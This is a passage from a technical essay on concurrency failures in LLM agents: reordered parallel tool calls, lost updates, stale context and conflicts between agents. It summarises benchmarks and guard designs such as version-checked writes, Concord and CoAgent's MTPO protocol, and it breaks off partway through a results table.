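GPT-4o mini wrote all five calls in one turn 18 times, and ToolNode reordered them every time. When a turn had two calls, ToolNode reordered them in 4 of 12 turns. Longer batches are riskier because, if the finishing order were random, n calls would stay in order with probability 1/n!, which is 1 in 2 for two calls and 1 in 120 for five.

The calls and the harness were real, but Khan simulated the tools with timed delays. When he gave every tool the same delay, no reordering occurred. The figure of 22 out of 30 therefore depends on the delays he chose and is weak evidence of how often reordering happens in deployed systems. The experiment does establish that ToolNode allows reordering and that the agent's transcript doesn't show it. `asyncio.gather` returns results in the order of the requests, whatever order the calls finished in, so the transcript looked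 correct in all 33 turns with several calls. Someone investigating the broken launch would find nothing wrong in the transcript.

*ToolNode doesn't collect all interrupts from parallel tool execution*, a LangGraph GitHub issue by jamesheavey, describes a related bug in which three drawing tools each pause to wait for an answer from the user. The model listed the circle tool first, but the square tool paused first, and ToolNode recorded only that pause. When the run resumed, the circle tool received the answer meant for the square tool. If the tools had been asking for permission, the user's approval of one action would have gone to another.

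### Which order counts as correct

In the launch example, the calls of one turn are steps of a single activity, and an activity's steps keep their order. On this reading, the only serial order is the one the model wrote, and it succeeds. Switching on traffic before creating the database fails even if the two calls never overlap, but this doesn't count as a serial order because it reverses the steps.

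That reading assumes that the calls should run in the order written. The earlier version of Anthropic's page described the calls in one turn as "unordered" and stated that Claude puts dependent calls in separate turns. Under that rule, ToolNode may run the five calls in any order, and the model made the mistake by putting dependent calls in one turn. If calls must instead run as written, GPT-4o mini's output was correct and the harness caused the failure. Anthropic's current page omits "unordered" and tells developers to choose a strategy that suits their tools. A developer who combines a model from one company with a harness from another therefore has to check which rule each follows.

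### The to-do list that disappeared

ByteDance's agent application deer-flow, which uses LangGraph, lost data in a way similar to the bank balance example. Issue 3123, filed in May 2026, describes a to-do list that is visible while the agent works and disappears when the run completes.

LangGraph keeps shared state in named fields. A field can have a merge function that combines a new value with the old one. Without one, the latest write replaces the old value. *Thread state*, a documentation page for deer-flow, shows a merge function for the agent's artifacts but none for its to-do list. According to the project's regression test, a late step in the run sent an update with an empty to-do field, which replaced the real list without raising an error.

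Khan reproduced the loss on an unmodified copy of LangGraph. Two to-do items were lost without deer-flow's merge function and kept with it. Pull request 3180 fixed the bug by adding that function, but the change conflicted with a LangChain component that declares the same field with a different type, which was reported as issue 3199. Undoing the fix brings the original bug back, so the components have to use the same definition of the field.

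This bug can occur without any steps overlapping. The step that wiped the list ran after the others, so a test that runs one step at a time can catch it, as the project's regression test does. Khan classes the bug as a silent lost update, and it does involve the same careless overwriting, but it isn't an interleaving-dependent failure.

LangGraph stops with an error when two parallel steps write the same field in the same round and the field has no merge function. Khan found that error message in the issues or pull requests of 34 outside projects, so developers evidently run into concurrent writes, though the count doesn't show how often. His better example of silent loss under real concurrency is a test on Letta, in which four agents added to one shared block of text and 18 of 24 additions disappeared.

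### Running only read-only calls together

Two calls that only read can't conflict with each other, so the simplest guard is for the harness to run read-only calls concurrently and all others one at a time. A tool's developer marks it as read-only. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents, this mark is called `readOnlyHint`. Vaughan explains that Codex could previously switch on parallel calls only for a whole server. Now, if a server marks three of its ten tools as read-only, those three can run concurrently, while the other seven still run one at a time.

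The guard works only if tools are marked correctly. A tool called "get next invoice number" sounds read-only, but it may advance a counter each time it runs. Anthropic advises against relying on such marks for security decisions.

The harness also has to avoid moving a read ahead of an earlier write. Suppose the model requests an edit to a file and then a read of the same file to check the edit. If the harness runs all the reads first, the model gets the old text back and may conclude that its edit failed.

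Finally, the guard is slower than it needs to be, since two writes to unrelated files have to wait for each other.

### Declaring what each call touches

AsyncFC, the system that Feng and colleagues built, allows unrelated writes to run together. The developer declares which resources each tool reads and which it writes. Resources have paths, like folders, so a tool that reads all of `/contacts` overlaps with one that writes `/contacts/alice`. It works like this:

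1. The model writes a call. AsyncFC immediately returns a placeholder for the result, and the model can carry on writing further calls.
2. The scheduler takes the calls in the order the model wrote them and compares each one's resources with those of the unfinished calls before it.
3. If they overlap and at least one of the two calls writes, the later call waits. Otherwise it starts at once.
4. When a call finishes, AsyncFC adds the real result to the model's context at the next break between turns.
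5. If a call fails, AsyncFC cancels the calls that depend on it and lets the rest continue.

In the bank example, both calls read and write the balance, so "add 20" waits, reads 110 and writes 130. In the screenshot example, the email call can take the placeholder as its attachment, and the scheduler holds the call until the file exists. The model still has to see the tables before it can write the SQL query, and AsyncFC provides a function the model can call to wait for a result.

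A tool that doesn't declare what it reads and writes is treated as reading and writing everything, so it never runs at the same time as another call. Forgetting a declaration therefore only slows the agent down, but an incomplete declaration can cause a race.

Feng and colleagues tested AsyncFC with GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 coding tasks. The agent ran 1.40 times as fast as one that executed its calls one at a time, and it solved 79.3% of the tasks, compared with 79.0% for the sequential agent. Running only the calls of the same turn in parallel gave a speedup of 1.04. Because shell commands come without declarations of what they touch, the researchers used rules to infer this from each command, and locked the whole directory if no rule matched. Python scripts and test runs always locked the whole directory, so finer rules could probably make the agent faster.

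The accuracy figures show that the model handles placeholders well, but they are weaker evidence about races. In the coding comparison, the researchers favored the parallel baseline by applying its changes in the written order, so races could not harm its results. They didn't do this in a test with GPT-4o on 150 tasks from a function-calling benchmark, where ordinary parallel calling scored 67.3% and sequential calling scored 68.0%, a difference of one task. But every call in that test had the same added delay of five seconds, and Khan saw no reordering when delays were equal.

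### Version-checked writes

AsyncFC's scheduler and the read-only rule are both part of the harness, so they can't make other writers wait. If a customer pays into the account while "add 10" is running, neither prevents the conflict. The version check described earlier can detect it, because the server receives changes from every writer. This check is a form of optimistic concurrency control, in which work proceeds without locks and a write is accepted only if the data read beforehand hasn't changed.

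Web servers can do this with a version label called an ETag and the "If-Match" header:

1. Both calls read the balance and receive "100, version 7".
2. "Add 10" sends the new balance 110 with the condition "if the version is still 7". The server accepts it, and the version becomes 8.
3. "Add 20" sends 120 with the same condition. The server refuses, because the version is now 8.
4. "Add 20" reads again, receives "110, version 8", and sends 130 with the condition "if the version is still 8". The server accepts.

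As with any conditional write, the server has to check and write atomically. The tool can handle the retry in step 4 without querying the model again, because adding 20 is right whatever the balance is. If the model had rewritten a paragraph based on the old text, the tool would have to return the refusal to the model, which would then need to read the new text and start again.

Version checks also reject some harmless writes, as Zheng and colleagues showed in their PostgreSQL tests. They don't prevent effects from happening in the wrong order, either. Switching on live traffic too early passes the check because it doesn't overwrite a newer version of anything, and an email has no version to check. For calls like these, the harness has to wait for each call to finish before starting the next. When Khan replaced ToolNode's dispatcher with one that did this, none of the 33 batches were reordered.

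### Won't a better model avoid the problem?

More capable models may not need all this machinery if they put dependent calls in separate turns, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in Khan's test. The test also included GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2, which date from 2024, but none of the strongest current models, which may well do better.

I doubt this settles the matter, would be the natural reply of anyone who has to write the tools.

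The model often can't tell from the tools' names and descriptions that two calls will conflict, and the code usually runs on a server it can't inspect. Tools called "apply discount" and "update shipping address" look unrelated, but both may load the whole customer record, change one field and save the whole record back. If both load the record before either saves it, the second save erases the change made by the first.

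Feng and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write the declarations for the benchmark's tools in advance, then compared the resulting conflicts with human labels on 1,812 pairs of functions. The model found 79.1% of the real conflicts and missed roughly 69 pairs. It had no other task at the time, whereas an agent has to notice conflicts in the middle of its work. The misses did no visible harm in the benchmark, where accuracy stayed at 68.0%, but a missed pair matters only when both calls are in progress at once.

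Developers also push models towards larger batches. Anthropic's page offers a prompt with the instruction to "err on the side of maximizing parallel tool calls". For tools that depend on each other, the page instead suggests an instruction to batch only independent calls. That helps with dependencies the model can recognise, like the one between creating a database and sending traffic to it, but it can't help with the customer record.

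## Stale context: facts that change after the agent has read them

Stale context is text in the model's context that was true when the agent read it but has since become false. Lyu and colleagues explained that the agent keeps relying on the old value until a new reading or a message corrects it. Agents often rely on values they never deliberately checked. For example, an agent may open a file to orient itself, see a number, and use it twenty steps later.

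*When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) gives an example. An agent maintains the code of an online shop and learns from a configuration file that orders of 100 or more ship free. Something outside the agent's view then lowers the threshold to 50. When a user asks whether an order of 60 ships free, the agent answers no.

If the edit comes before the agent reads the file, the agent sees 50 and answers yes. If the edit comes after the agent answers, "no" was correct when the agent said it. The answer is wrong only when the edit falls between the read and the answer, so the failure depends on how the events interleave.

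Liu and colleagues define staleness formally. Let o_i be what the agent saw when it read a resource R at step i, and let read_j(R) be what it would see by reading R again at a later step j. Then

o_i is stale at step j if o_i is still in the context and o_i ≠ read_j(R)

Stale context causes a failure only if the agent treats o_i as current and produces output that conflicts with read_j(R). The old shipping threshold, for example, does no harm if nobody asks about shipping.

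### What stale context is not

A TOCTOU gap lies between a specific check and the action that depends on it, so a programmer can often find the pair and close the gap. Stale context can arise without a deliberate check, from something the agent read many steps earlier, and may lead to a wrong answer or a bad plan instead of a wrong action. It is harder to guard against because it isn't obvious which earlier readings the agent should repeat.

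Stale context differs from forgetting in a long context, where the right information is present but the model fails to use it. In the shop example, the number 50 appears nowhere in the context, so a model with perfect recall would give the same wrong answer. Rereading the file would put both numbers in the context, but the agent may still answer with the old one. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, call this "stale binding", and it limits how much rereading can help.

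With stale context, the agent relies on a fact that it looked up but that has since changed. An agent can also rely on outdated training knowledge, but that information was already false when the run began. The agent then fails in every order of events, and looking the fact up solves the problem.

### The stale-generation condition

Khan gives a condition that a program can check on a recorded run. Each operation has three phases: an agent reads some items from shared memory, generates text for a while, and then writes its result. Take two operations i and j by different agents, and an item c that i read and j wrote. "Stale generation" has occurred when

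read_time(i) < write_time(j) < write_time(i)

and read_value(i, c) ≠ write_value(j, c)

One agent reads an item, another agent writes a different value to it, and the first agent then commits work based on the old value.

In Khan's travel example, c is the trip date, i is the flight booking, and j is the user's update through another agent. Suppose the booking agent reads "14 June" at time 1, the update writes "21 June" at time 2, and the booking agent sends the booking at time 3. The times are in the required order and the dates differ, so the condition holds.

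The booking agent never writes to the trip date, so this is not a lost update. A guard that only stops agents from overwriting each other would let this booking through.

The condition can hold when nothing is wrong. If the user moves the trip to 21 June and then back to 14 June before the booking goes out, the booking is correct, but the first change still satisfies the condition. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, the agent's reading is not stale at that point, because a new reading would return the same date. The condition can also miss real staleness. It covers only writes that agents make to the shared memory, so it would not catch an airline raising a fare on its own website.

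### How often the condition held, and how often it mattered

Khan ran 300 sessions with GPT-4o, 100 for each of three workloads, and counted the sessions in which the condition held at least once:

| Workload | What the agents do | Sessions with stale generation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Plan-execute | A planner writes a plan, then an executor reads it and writes a result | 1% (0 to 3) |
| Triage | A reporter writes a ticket, a triager sets its priority, an engineer reads both and writes a resolution | 35% (26 to 44) |
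| Edit-review | An editor and a reviewer both read a document before either writes | 100% |

The highest and lowest rates follow largely from how Khan designed the workloads. In edit-review, the agents take turns in a fixed order that makes both read before either writes, so the condition always holds. In plan-execute, the agents work strictly one after the other, so it shouldn't hold, and the single exception probably came from an agent rereading when its instructions didn't call for it. Only the triage rate depended much on the model's behavior, and it still reflects a pipeline that Khan built. The rates show that the detector can tell workloads apart, but they don't measure how common stale generation is in deployed systems.

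Two further tests suggest that the rate depends on whether agents read and revise shared data. Khan built six scenarios in the style of public templates for the agent frameworks LangGraph and AutoGen. The condition held in 90 of 100 sessions of the one scenario where agents read and revised a shared workspace, and in none of the 500 sessions of the other five, which had no shared workspace. Khan also searched 600 recorded runs from MAST-Data, a public collection of multi-agent traces, and found no cases. That puts the rate for such runs below about 0.6%, but more than half of the collection couldn't be converted for the search, and few of the converted runs had agents reading shared data that others later changed.

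Khan then tested whether the stale reading changed the agents' decisions. He gave the model the old and new values in turn, kept the rest of the context the same, and compared the results. The reviewer's decision changed in all 43 cases, the engineer's in 18 of 33, and the editor's in none of 100. The reviewer's decision depends on the content of the document it is assessing, while the editor was writing a definition that didn't depend on what it had read. Every session in edit-review met the condition, but only 43 of the 143 occurrences would have changed a decision.

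In all of those cases the agent read an item before anyone had written to it, so the stale value was empty. To test changes between non-empty values, Khan used a separate task in which the model assigns a priority to a ticket. The priority changed in 150 of 200 trials, mostly when the old and new values fell on opposite sides of a boundary between two priorities.

### Reports that arrive while the agent is working

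Context can also go stale when a main agent delegates parts of its task to subagents and continues working while they run. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a software repair in which subagent A reports that the tests pass, and subagent B's clean-up then changes the code. A's report stays in the main agent's context, and no message marks it as outdated. The main agent should adapt its repair to the new code and rerun the affected tests. It should also keep the server setup that subagent C has finished, because the clean-up didn't affect it.

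Async-RBench has 200 tasks adapted from five existing benchmarks, with 25 for each of eight scenarios. The subagents work at the same time in separate workspaces. When one finishes, a controller holds its result until the task reaches a chosen state, for example until the main agent has received another result or created a certain file. The controller then adds the result to the main agent's next prompt. It delivers one result at a time and by default lets the main agent respond up to four times before delivering the next. If a result waits too long, the controller releases it anyway so the run can't get stuck. The main agent has to work out for itself whether each result is valid and what it affects.

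Each task has one target event, the arrival on which the agent is scored. The last column gives the mean response score of nine agents, out of 100:

| Scenario | Example | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed authority | An invoice's details arrive after the agent has checked its folder and summary table | 29.1 |
| Staleness and ordering | An old offer arrives after the agent has saved a newer agreement | 40.2 |
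| Conflicting results | New evidence arrives after the agent has ranked the causes of a slow database | 31.2 |
| Duplication and replay | The same completion message arrives twice | 8.6 |
| Partial to complete | Some columns of a table arrive before the full table | 21.3 |
| Subagent failure | A subagent declines its part of a delivery job | 12.2 |
| Scope and dependencies | An audio track has to play across all slides, but the agent planned for one | 57.5 |
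| Resource stragglers | A key diagnosis is late while fewer subagents can run | 60.7 |

The score comes from a list of requirements that the agent never sees. Four parts concern the process: the changes the agent must make (C), the valid work it must keep (R), the changes it must not make (F), and the checks it must run again (V). A fifth part, O, concerns the final outcome. Each part scores between 0 and 1. P is the average of the process parts that apply to the task, Q is the score for O, and

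response score = 100 × (P + Q) / 2

In one run, GPT-5.6 Terra was writing a research proposal when a result arrived that added requirements for speed and memory use. The agent included them (C = 1) and kept the original research goals (R = 1), but never properly checked the revised text (V = 0). The task had no forbidden change, so F didn't apply and P was 2/3. The final proposal met the requirements, so Q was 1, and the score was 100 × (2/3 + 1) / 2 ≈ 83.3.

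To test the score, Zeng and colleagues compared it with a low and a high reference for three of the agents. Continuations that the model had generated without seeing the new result scored between 3.7 and 16.1, while programs written to handle each event correctly scored between 96.4 and 98.8. The score therefore reflects whether the agent responded to the event, and the requirements are achievable.

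### What the nine agents achieved

The nine agents used models such as Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro. None used the strongest current models. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest overall response score, 45.1, and Gemini 3 Flash High had the lowest, 19.2. An agent scored zero if it ended its run before the target result arrived, so low scores partly reflect stopping too early.

Zeng and colleagues also compared two ways of delivering subagents' results to the main agent. In asynchronous delivery, results arrived one by one while the main agent worked, and in batched delivery they arrived together after every subagent had finished. Each of the nine agents tested attempted every task three times in each mode. On average, they completed 26.0% of tasks with asynchronous delivery and 29.7% with batched delivery. Every agent did worse with asynchronous delivery, by 1.0 to 6.0 percentage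 points.

The paper gives no uncertainty intervals for these success rates or for the overall response scores. It reports only the standard deviations of the scenario scores over the three repetitions, which range from 0.2 to 3.2 points. By a rough calculation that treats all 600 runs per agent and mode as independent, the 95% margin of error on each agent's drop would be between 4 and 6 points, and only the drops for GPT-5.6 Luna (5.8) and Gemini 3 Flash High (6.0) would exceed their margins. The real margins could be wider, because repeated runs of one task tend to succeed or fail together, or narrower, because both modes used the same tasks.

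The fact that all nine agents did worse is stronger evidence than any single agent's drop. If delivery made no difference and each agent were equally likely to do better or worse, all nine would do worse only once in 512 times. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence because the agents attempted the same tasks, so their results are not fully independent.

Even if the drop is real, stale context may not be the cause. In two tasks, agents failed because they didn't wait for information. In a scheduling task, Qwen3.5 27B gave its final answer while a subagent still held half of the plans, which ended the run before they arrived. In a database recovery task, two agents started work before any report had arrived and filled in records from assumptions instead of decoding the log. The "delayed authority" and "staleness and ordering" scenarios test stale context more directly, and agents averaged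 29.1 and 40.2 on them, respectively.

Zeng and colleagues also told three agents to rebuild their remaining plan after every result, while keeping finished work. This raised the response scores by 2.6 to 3.5 points and the number of model calls by 7.5 to 10.2%. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the score rose from 39.7 to 42.3. That gain probably exceeds the variation between repetitions, which should be under one point for its overall score if the scenarios vary independently. But it is small, given that a correct response scores close to 100. The paper doesn't report whether the agents rebuilt their plans, so they may have ignored the instruction, or followed it and planned badly.

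### Throwing away work that is still valid

An agent can also overreact to a change. If it restarts whenever something changes, it may send the same email twice, delete files it had already verified, and use up calls it needs for the rest of the task. In Async-RBench, the two scenarios with the lowest scores both emphasize leaving good work alone. In one, the agent receives a duplicate report and should do nothing, because the report contains nothing new. In the other, a subagent fails, and the agent should redo only that subagent's part. The low scores don't prove that overreaction is the main difficulty, because they include runs that ended too early and the scenarios use different tasks.

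In Khan's edit-review results, a guard that restarted the agent at each of the 143 occurrences of stale generation would have wasted 100 restarts, because the agent would have reached the same decision. Khan also measured the extra token use from restarts in 155 paired sessions with GPT-4o mini, using a guard that rejected work when something the agent had read had changed. The percentage increase in token use was about 1.08 times the rejection rate, or roughly one extra generation per rejection. A guard that rejects a quarter of all attempts would therefore increase token use by about 27%.

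*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes a more selective rule based on the read set, which is everything an agent has read and may be relying on. A result stays valid if nothing in its read set has changed since the agent produced it. The agent can then keep the unaffected parts of its plan and redo only the rest. This requires a record of what each result relied on, which is difficult to get when the agent is a language model.

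Even this rule discards too much if the read set is coarse. Lyu and colleagues point out that an agent may scan a whole file, and another agent may then add a line to a log in that file without changing anything the first agent needs. Liu and colleagues handle some of these cases by recording which lines the agent read, so an edit elsewhere in the file doesn't count as a change to what it read.

### Judging when information is too old

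An agent often gets no notice that a value has changed, so it has to judge from how long ago it read the value whether to look again. A share price from three hours ago needs a new lookup, while an airline's baggage rules from three minutes ago don't. Models have no direct sense of this interval because, as *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) explains, they observe tokens, not elapsed time.

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested whether time stamps solve the problem. They built 1,864 conversations in which an agent looks something up and the user later asks a question that the earlier result could answer. Each conversation had three versions, with different delays before the last question. At least five people judged whether the agent should use its tool again or answer directly, and the researchers kept the 3,016 versions on which the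 judges clearly agreed.

The score is the average of two rates: how often the model calls the tool when people want it to, and how often it answers directly when they prefer that. A model that always calls the tool scores 50%, and so does one that guesses. Without time stamps, the best of 18 models scored just above 55%. With a time stamp on every message, none scored above 65%.

Most models responded to the time stamps by calling tools more often in both kinds of case, so they became more cautious without becoming much better at telling the cases apart. The models may not have had trouble with the arithmetic, since stating the elapsed time outright, for example "2 minutes passed", improved the score by at most 1 to 4 points. Fewer than 4% of the reasoning texts from six Qwen3 models mentioned a time stamp. Models also called tools more often as conversations got longer, which suggests that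 they use the number of turns as a rough substitute for time.

A general reminder that time passes had little or no effect. Detailed instructions with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably, but did little for most of the other models. Training on human preferences brought large gains in five small open models, including on kinds of scenario absent from the training data. The models in this study are now old, and newer ones may do better. The study measures agreement with people's judgement of when to look again, not whether the agent's answers were correct.

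### Re-reading, time stamps and change notices

Liu and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of guards. They took 40 questions that require combining facts from several documents, stored the documents as files, and altered one or more of the facts. As soon as the agent had read an altered fact, the test restored the original. The agent's context was then stale, and the correct answer was the one in the restored file. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 40:

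| Guard | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| Notice that a file has changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| Agent must view the exact changes before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Harness repairs the context (Concord) | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| No change to any file, for comparison | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The notice named the file but didn't include the new text. When GLM 5.2 received a notice and then read a file again, it answered correctly in 17 of 18 cases. When it didn't read again, it answered correctly in 6 of 22. This wasn't a controlled comparison, because the agent chose whether to re-read, and in 14 of the 22 cases the notice came only when the agent was already trying to answer. Still, the results suggest that a notice without the new text helps mainly by prompting the agent to re-read.

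Making the agent view the changes worked better but used more tokens. GLM 5.2 used about 663,000 tokens over the 40 tasks, compared with 409,000 without any guard and 390,000 with Concord, the system that Liu and colleagues built. Concord records which file and lines each tool result came from. When a file changes, it finds the affected text in the context. It updates that text in place if the change is small, and otherwise removes it and makes the agent read the file again.

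Forty correct answers out of forty is a strong result, but the test is small. A guard that fails 7% of the time would still get a perfect score about once in twenty attempts. The tested version of Concord also detects only changes made through one particular editing tool, so it would miss edits a person makes in another program. And because Concord rewrites earlier parts of the context, the provider may have to repeat computation it could otherwise reuse, which the token counts don't include.

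A notice can also be more informative than the one in this test. Lyu and colleagues built CoAgent, a system that notifies agents of conflicting actions by others, and a low-cost model misjudged a notice's relevance in only 5% of trials. Agents do worse when they have to infer the conflict themselves. *STALE* (2026) tests this with 400 scenarios in which new information invalidates an earlier memory, and the best model reached 55.2% accuracy.

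Work by Guo and colleagues suggests that change notices should include the current value, not just what changed. They gave models logs of 2,048 operations, such as parcels moving between warehouse slots, and asked for the current contents of one slot. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, although nine of Opus's failures were responses that reached the length limit. Both models answered all 40 correctly when given the final state. An agent that receives a long series of change notices has to reconstruct the current state in a similar way, which it can avoid by re-reading the source.

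Weaker models can still answer wrongly when the current value is in the context. When Guo and colleagues put the correct value immediately before the question, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 38% to 88%, but Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 42% to 65%. Re-reading also leaves a short gap before the action in which the value can change, as the browser guard did, so an action that must not go wrong still needs a condition that the server enforces.

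The evidence for time stamps is weaker than for the other guards. They show how old a reading is, but not whether the value has since changed, and the models that Cheng and colleagues tested made little use of them. They may be more useful to the harness, which could apply a fixed rule such as "never act on a price more than ten seconds old" without relying on the model's judgement.

All of these guards have trouble with text the agent derived from an old reading. If the shop agent has already written "charge shipping on the order of 60" in its plan, correcting the threshold in the file's text doesn't change the plan. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Concord doesn't revise summaries, plans or decisions. Such leftover text can also lead a model to give the old value. In a test by Guo and colleagues, the text explicitly called the old value outdated, but Qwen2.5-7B still gave it in 14.8%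 of answers when a mention of it was far from the question, and in 36.7% when the same mention was close. GPT-4o never gave the old value with either placement.

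## Several agents at work: wrong results with no wrong step

Parallel calls from one model pass through one harness, which can put them in order. Separate agents often have no shared harness to order their calls, so one agent's work can undermine another's even when they never write to the same thing.

### The canary that copied a bad image

Lyu and colleagues measured such a failure on a live Kubernetes cluster. A Kubernetes deployment describes a service the cluster should run, including its image (the packaged software). A faulty rollout had put three deployments, geo, profile and reservation, on the wrong image. Agent A's task, taken from Microsoft Research's AIOpsLab benchmark, was to find every affected deployment and restore the correct image. Agent B had to prepare a canary release for geo. This meant reading geo's current image and creating a second deployment, geo-canary, with the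 same image, to receive a small share of live traffic.

| Time | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A lists all deployments | A finds three with the bad image |
| 4.5 s | B reads geo's image | B gets the bad image |
| 6.1 s | B creates geo-canary with that image | A fourth deployment has the bad image |
| 8.2 s | A fixes the three deployments it found | Only geo-canary still has the bad image |

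Both agents reported success. If A had finished before B started, B would have copied the repaired image. If B had finished first, A's list would have included geo-canary as a fourth bad deployment, and A would have fixed it too. Either serial order would have left geo-canary with the correct image, so the actual result matches neither. The failure produced no errors because geo-canary had no running copies yet. The bad software would have started only at the next release, with live users on it.

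Lyu and colleagues write that no stronger model would have acted differently, which goes a little too far. A's closing check listed the new canary, but A decided that it was outside the incident. A more suspicious agent might have looked at the canary's image. But if B had created the canary just after that check, being more careful would not have helped A.

### Counting the fifteen orders

Lyu and colleagues don't count the possible orders, but there are few enough to count by hand. A makes four calls, a list and then three fixes. Suppose it fixes geo first. B makes two calls, a read and then a create, so there are C(6, 2) = 15 interleavings. The canary keeps the bad image when B reads geo before A fixes it and A makes its list before B creates the canary.

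| When B reads geo's image | Orders | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before A's list | 5 | 4 |
| Between A's list and its fix to geo | 4 | 4 |
| After A's fix to geo | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 8 |

The one success in the top row is the serial order in which B finishes before A starts. A then makes a fourth fix, which doesn't affect the count. The six successes after the fix to geo are the other serial order and five interleaved orders that give the same result. So 8 of the 15 orders fail, but both serial orders pass.

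The number of orders that fail depends on when A fixes geo. If A fixes it second, 11 fail, and if A fixes it last, 13 fail.

A test that picked one of the 15 orders at random would therefore find the fault more than half the time. Two real agents that start together would probably hit it even more often, because agents tend to read early and write late. In that case, A makes its list before the canary exists, and B reads geo before A has fixed it.

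### Separate files and clean merges

A common precaution is to give each agent its own files to change, which prevents lost updates because no two agents write to the same file. Lyu and colleagues mention that Claude Code's agent teams feature prompts agents to do this. The canary case fails even though it follows this rule, with A writing to three existing deployments and B writing only to a new one. The failure comes from what B read, and the rule doesn't restrict reading.

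Giving each agent a private copy of everything doesn't fix this either. Suppose the cluster's settings were files in the version control system git, and each agent worked on its own branch. B's branch would start with the bad image in geo's file, and B would copy it into a new file. A would correct three other files. Git would merge the two branches without reporting a conflict, and the canary would have the bad image.

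Git fails to detect the conflict in Yang and colleagues' renamed-function example for the same reason. The agent that renames the function may update every call in its own copy, but the other agent's new call isn't in that copy. Git compares each branch with their common ancestor and reports a conflict mainly when both have changed the same lines, or when one has deleted a file that the other has edited. Here the new call and the renamed function are in different files, so git merges both changes, and the merged program calls a function that no longer exists.

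*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) sorts conflicts between two changes into three layers. A textual conflict stops the merge. In a build conflict, the changes merge cleanly but the result won't compile, for example when one agent adds a required parameter to a function and another writes a call without it. In a semantic conflict, the merged code compiles but does the wrong thing. The canary is like a semantic conflict because every setting in it is valid. A compiler or a test suite can catch the renamed function, but only a check that compares the canary's image with geo's would catch the canary.

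A lot of state also can't be copied and merged. A running cluster or a production database exists once, and changes to it take effect immediately.

### Locks, restarts and notices

Databases have two classic ways to guarantee a serializable result, and Lyu and colleagues tried both on the canary case.

In two-phase locking, an agent takes a shared lock on everything it reads and an exclusive lock on everything it writes, and holds them until it finishes. Several agents can hold a shared lock on the same item, but an exclusive lock keeps all other agents out. This works well when a transaction lasts milliseconds, but an agent may hold its locks for minutes, and two agents can easily deadlock, each waiting for a lock the other holds. In the canary case, A had locked the whole set of deployments by listing them, so B couldn't add one, while B's lock on geo stopped A from fixing it. After about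 16 seconds neither agent could continue. The system then undid B's work and restarted B, which had to wait for A to finish. The two tasks took 53.1 seconds, slightly longer than the 50.2 seconds they took when run one after the other.

Under optimistic concurrency control, neither agent waits, and conflicts are detected only at the final check. B had started by reading the state of the entire cluster, so each of A's three fixes changed something B had read. B failed the check, and the error did not identify which part of its work was affected. B discarded about 32 seconds of work and started over, and the pair took 63.7 seconds.

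Lyu and colleagues built CoAgent around a third approach, which uses the model's own judgement to avoid most of the waiting and restarting. They call the protocol MTPO, for Monotonic Trajectory Pre-Order. It works like this:

1. The system ranks the agents when they start. The final result has to match the serial order given by the ranks.
2. When an agent reads something, it sees the changes made by lower-ranked agents but not those made by higher-ranked ones.
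3. Writes take effect at once. If a lower-ranked agent's write arrives late, the system undoes the higher-ranked writes to the same object where necessary and puts everything back in rank order.
4. If an agent changes something that a higher-ranked agent has already read, the system sends the higher-ranked agent a notice with the new value. That agent decides whether its work depended on the old value and repairs only the affected part.

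In the canary case, A ranked below B. When A fixed geo, 15.7 seconds into the run, the system notified B. At its next step, B read geo again, saw that only the canary's image was affected, and corrected it with a single command. B finished the repair 6.4 seconds after A's fix, and the whole run took 32.8 seconds. A didn't need to know about the canary, because in the order "A first, then B" the canary doesn't exist when A makes its list.

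Notices go only from lower to higher ranks, because notices in both directions might never stop. Suppose x and y both start at 8. Agent 1 has to set x to half of y, and agent 2 has to set y to half of x. Each reads 8 and writes 4. With two-way notices, each learns that its input has changed and writes 2, then 1, and so on. With one-way notices, agent 1 stops after writing x = 4, and agent 2 learns that x is now 4, changes y to 2, and stops. Running agent 1 and then agent 2 gives the same values.

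### What the guarantee assumes

Lyu and colleagues sketch a proof that MTPO gives serializable results under three assumptions.

- Each agent would succeed if it ran alone from any starting state that a serial order could give it. Without this, the failure has nothing to do with concurrency.
- Every action goes through a registered tool that declares what it reads and writes, and the agent takes in each notice before its next action.
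- An agent that receives a notice correctly judges what the change affects and repairs exactly that.

The second assumption takes the most engineering. Agents tend to work through a command line, where one command can read or change almost anything. Lyu and colleagues cite a measurement from S-Bus in which a monitor watching the agents' web traffic missed 74% of the reads in a coding workload. They use a separate agent, which can read the system but not change it, to build tools with declared effects whenever a working agent needs one. Over 71 AIOpsLab tasks it built 25 tools. Agents using them solved 63 tasks, compared with 45 for an agent with an ordinary command line, and took 80% as long. This shows that the restriction needn't make agents less capable, but it doesn't test concurrency.

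Each tool that writes also needs a way to undo its effect, and it must save whatever the undo requires before it acts. For example, a tool that deletes a database first copies its contents. Nothing can undo a payment or an email to a customer, so CoAgent delays such actions until all lower-ranked agents have finished.

### Ten pairs that conflict on purpose

To compare the protocols, Lyu and colleagues took five tasks from AIOpsLab and five from WorkBench, a simulated office with calendars, email and customer records. Neither benchmark makes agents compete, so they paired each task with a second one written to cause a textbook concurrency fault. They ran each pair ten times under each protocol, using the inexpensive model DeepSeek V4 Flash. They counted a trial as correct if the final state met handwritten conditions that hold when the two tasks run one after the other, in either order.

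| Protocol | Correct trials | Speed (serial = 1) | Tokens (serial = 1) | Deadlocks or aborts per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | The reference | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| No coordination | 13% | About 1.5 | About 1 | 0 |
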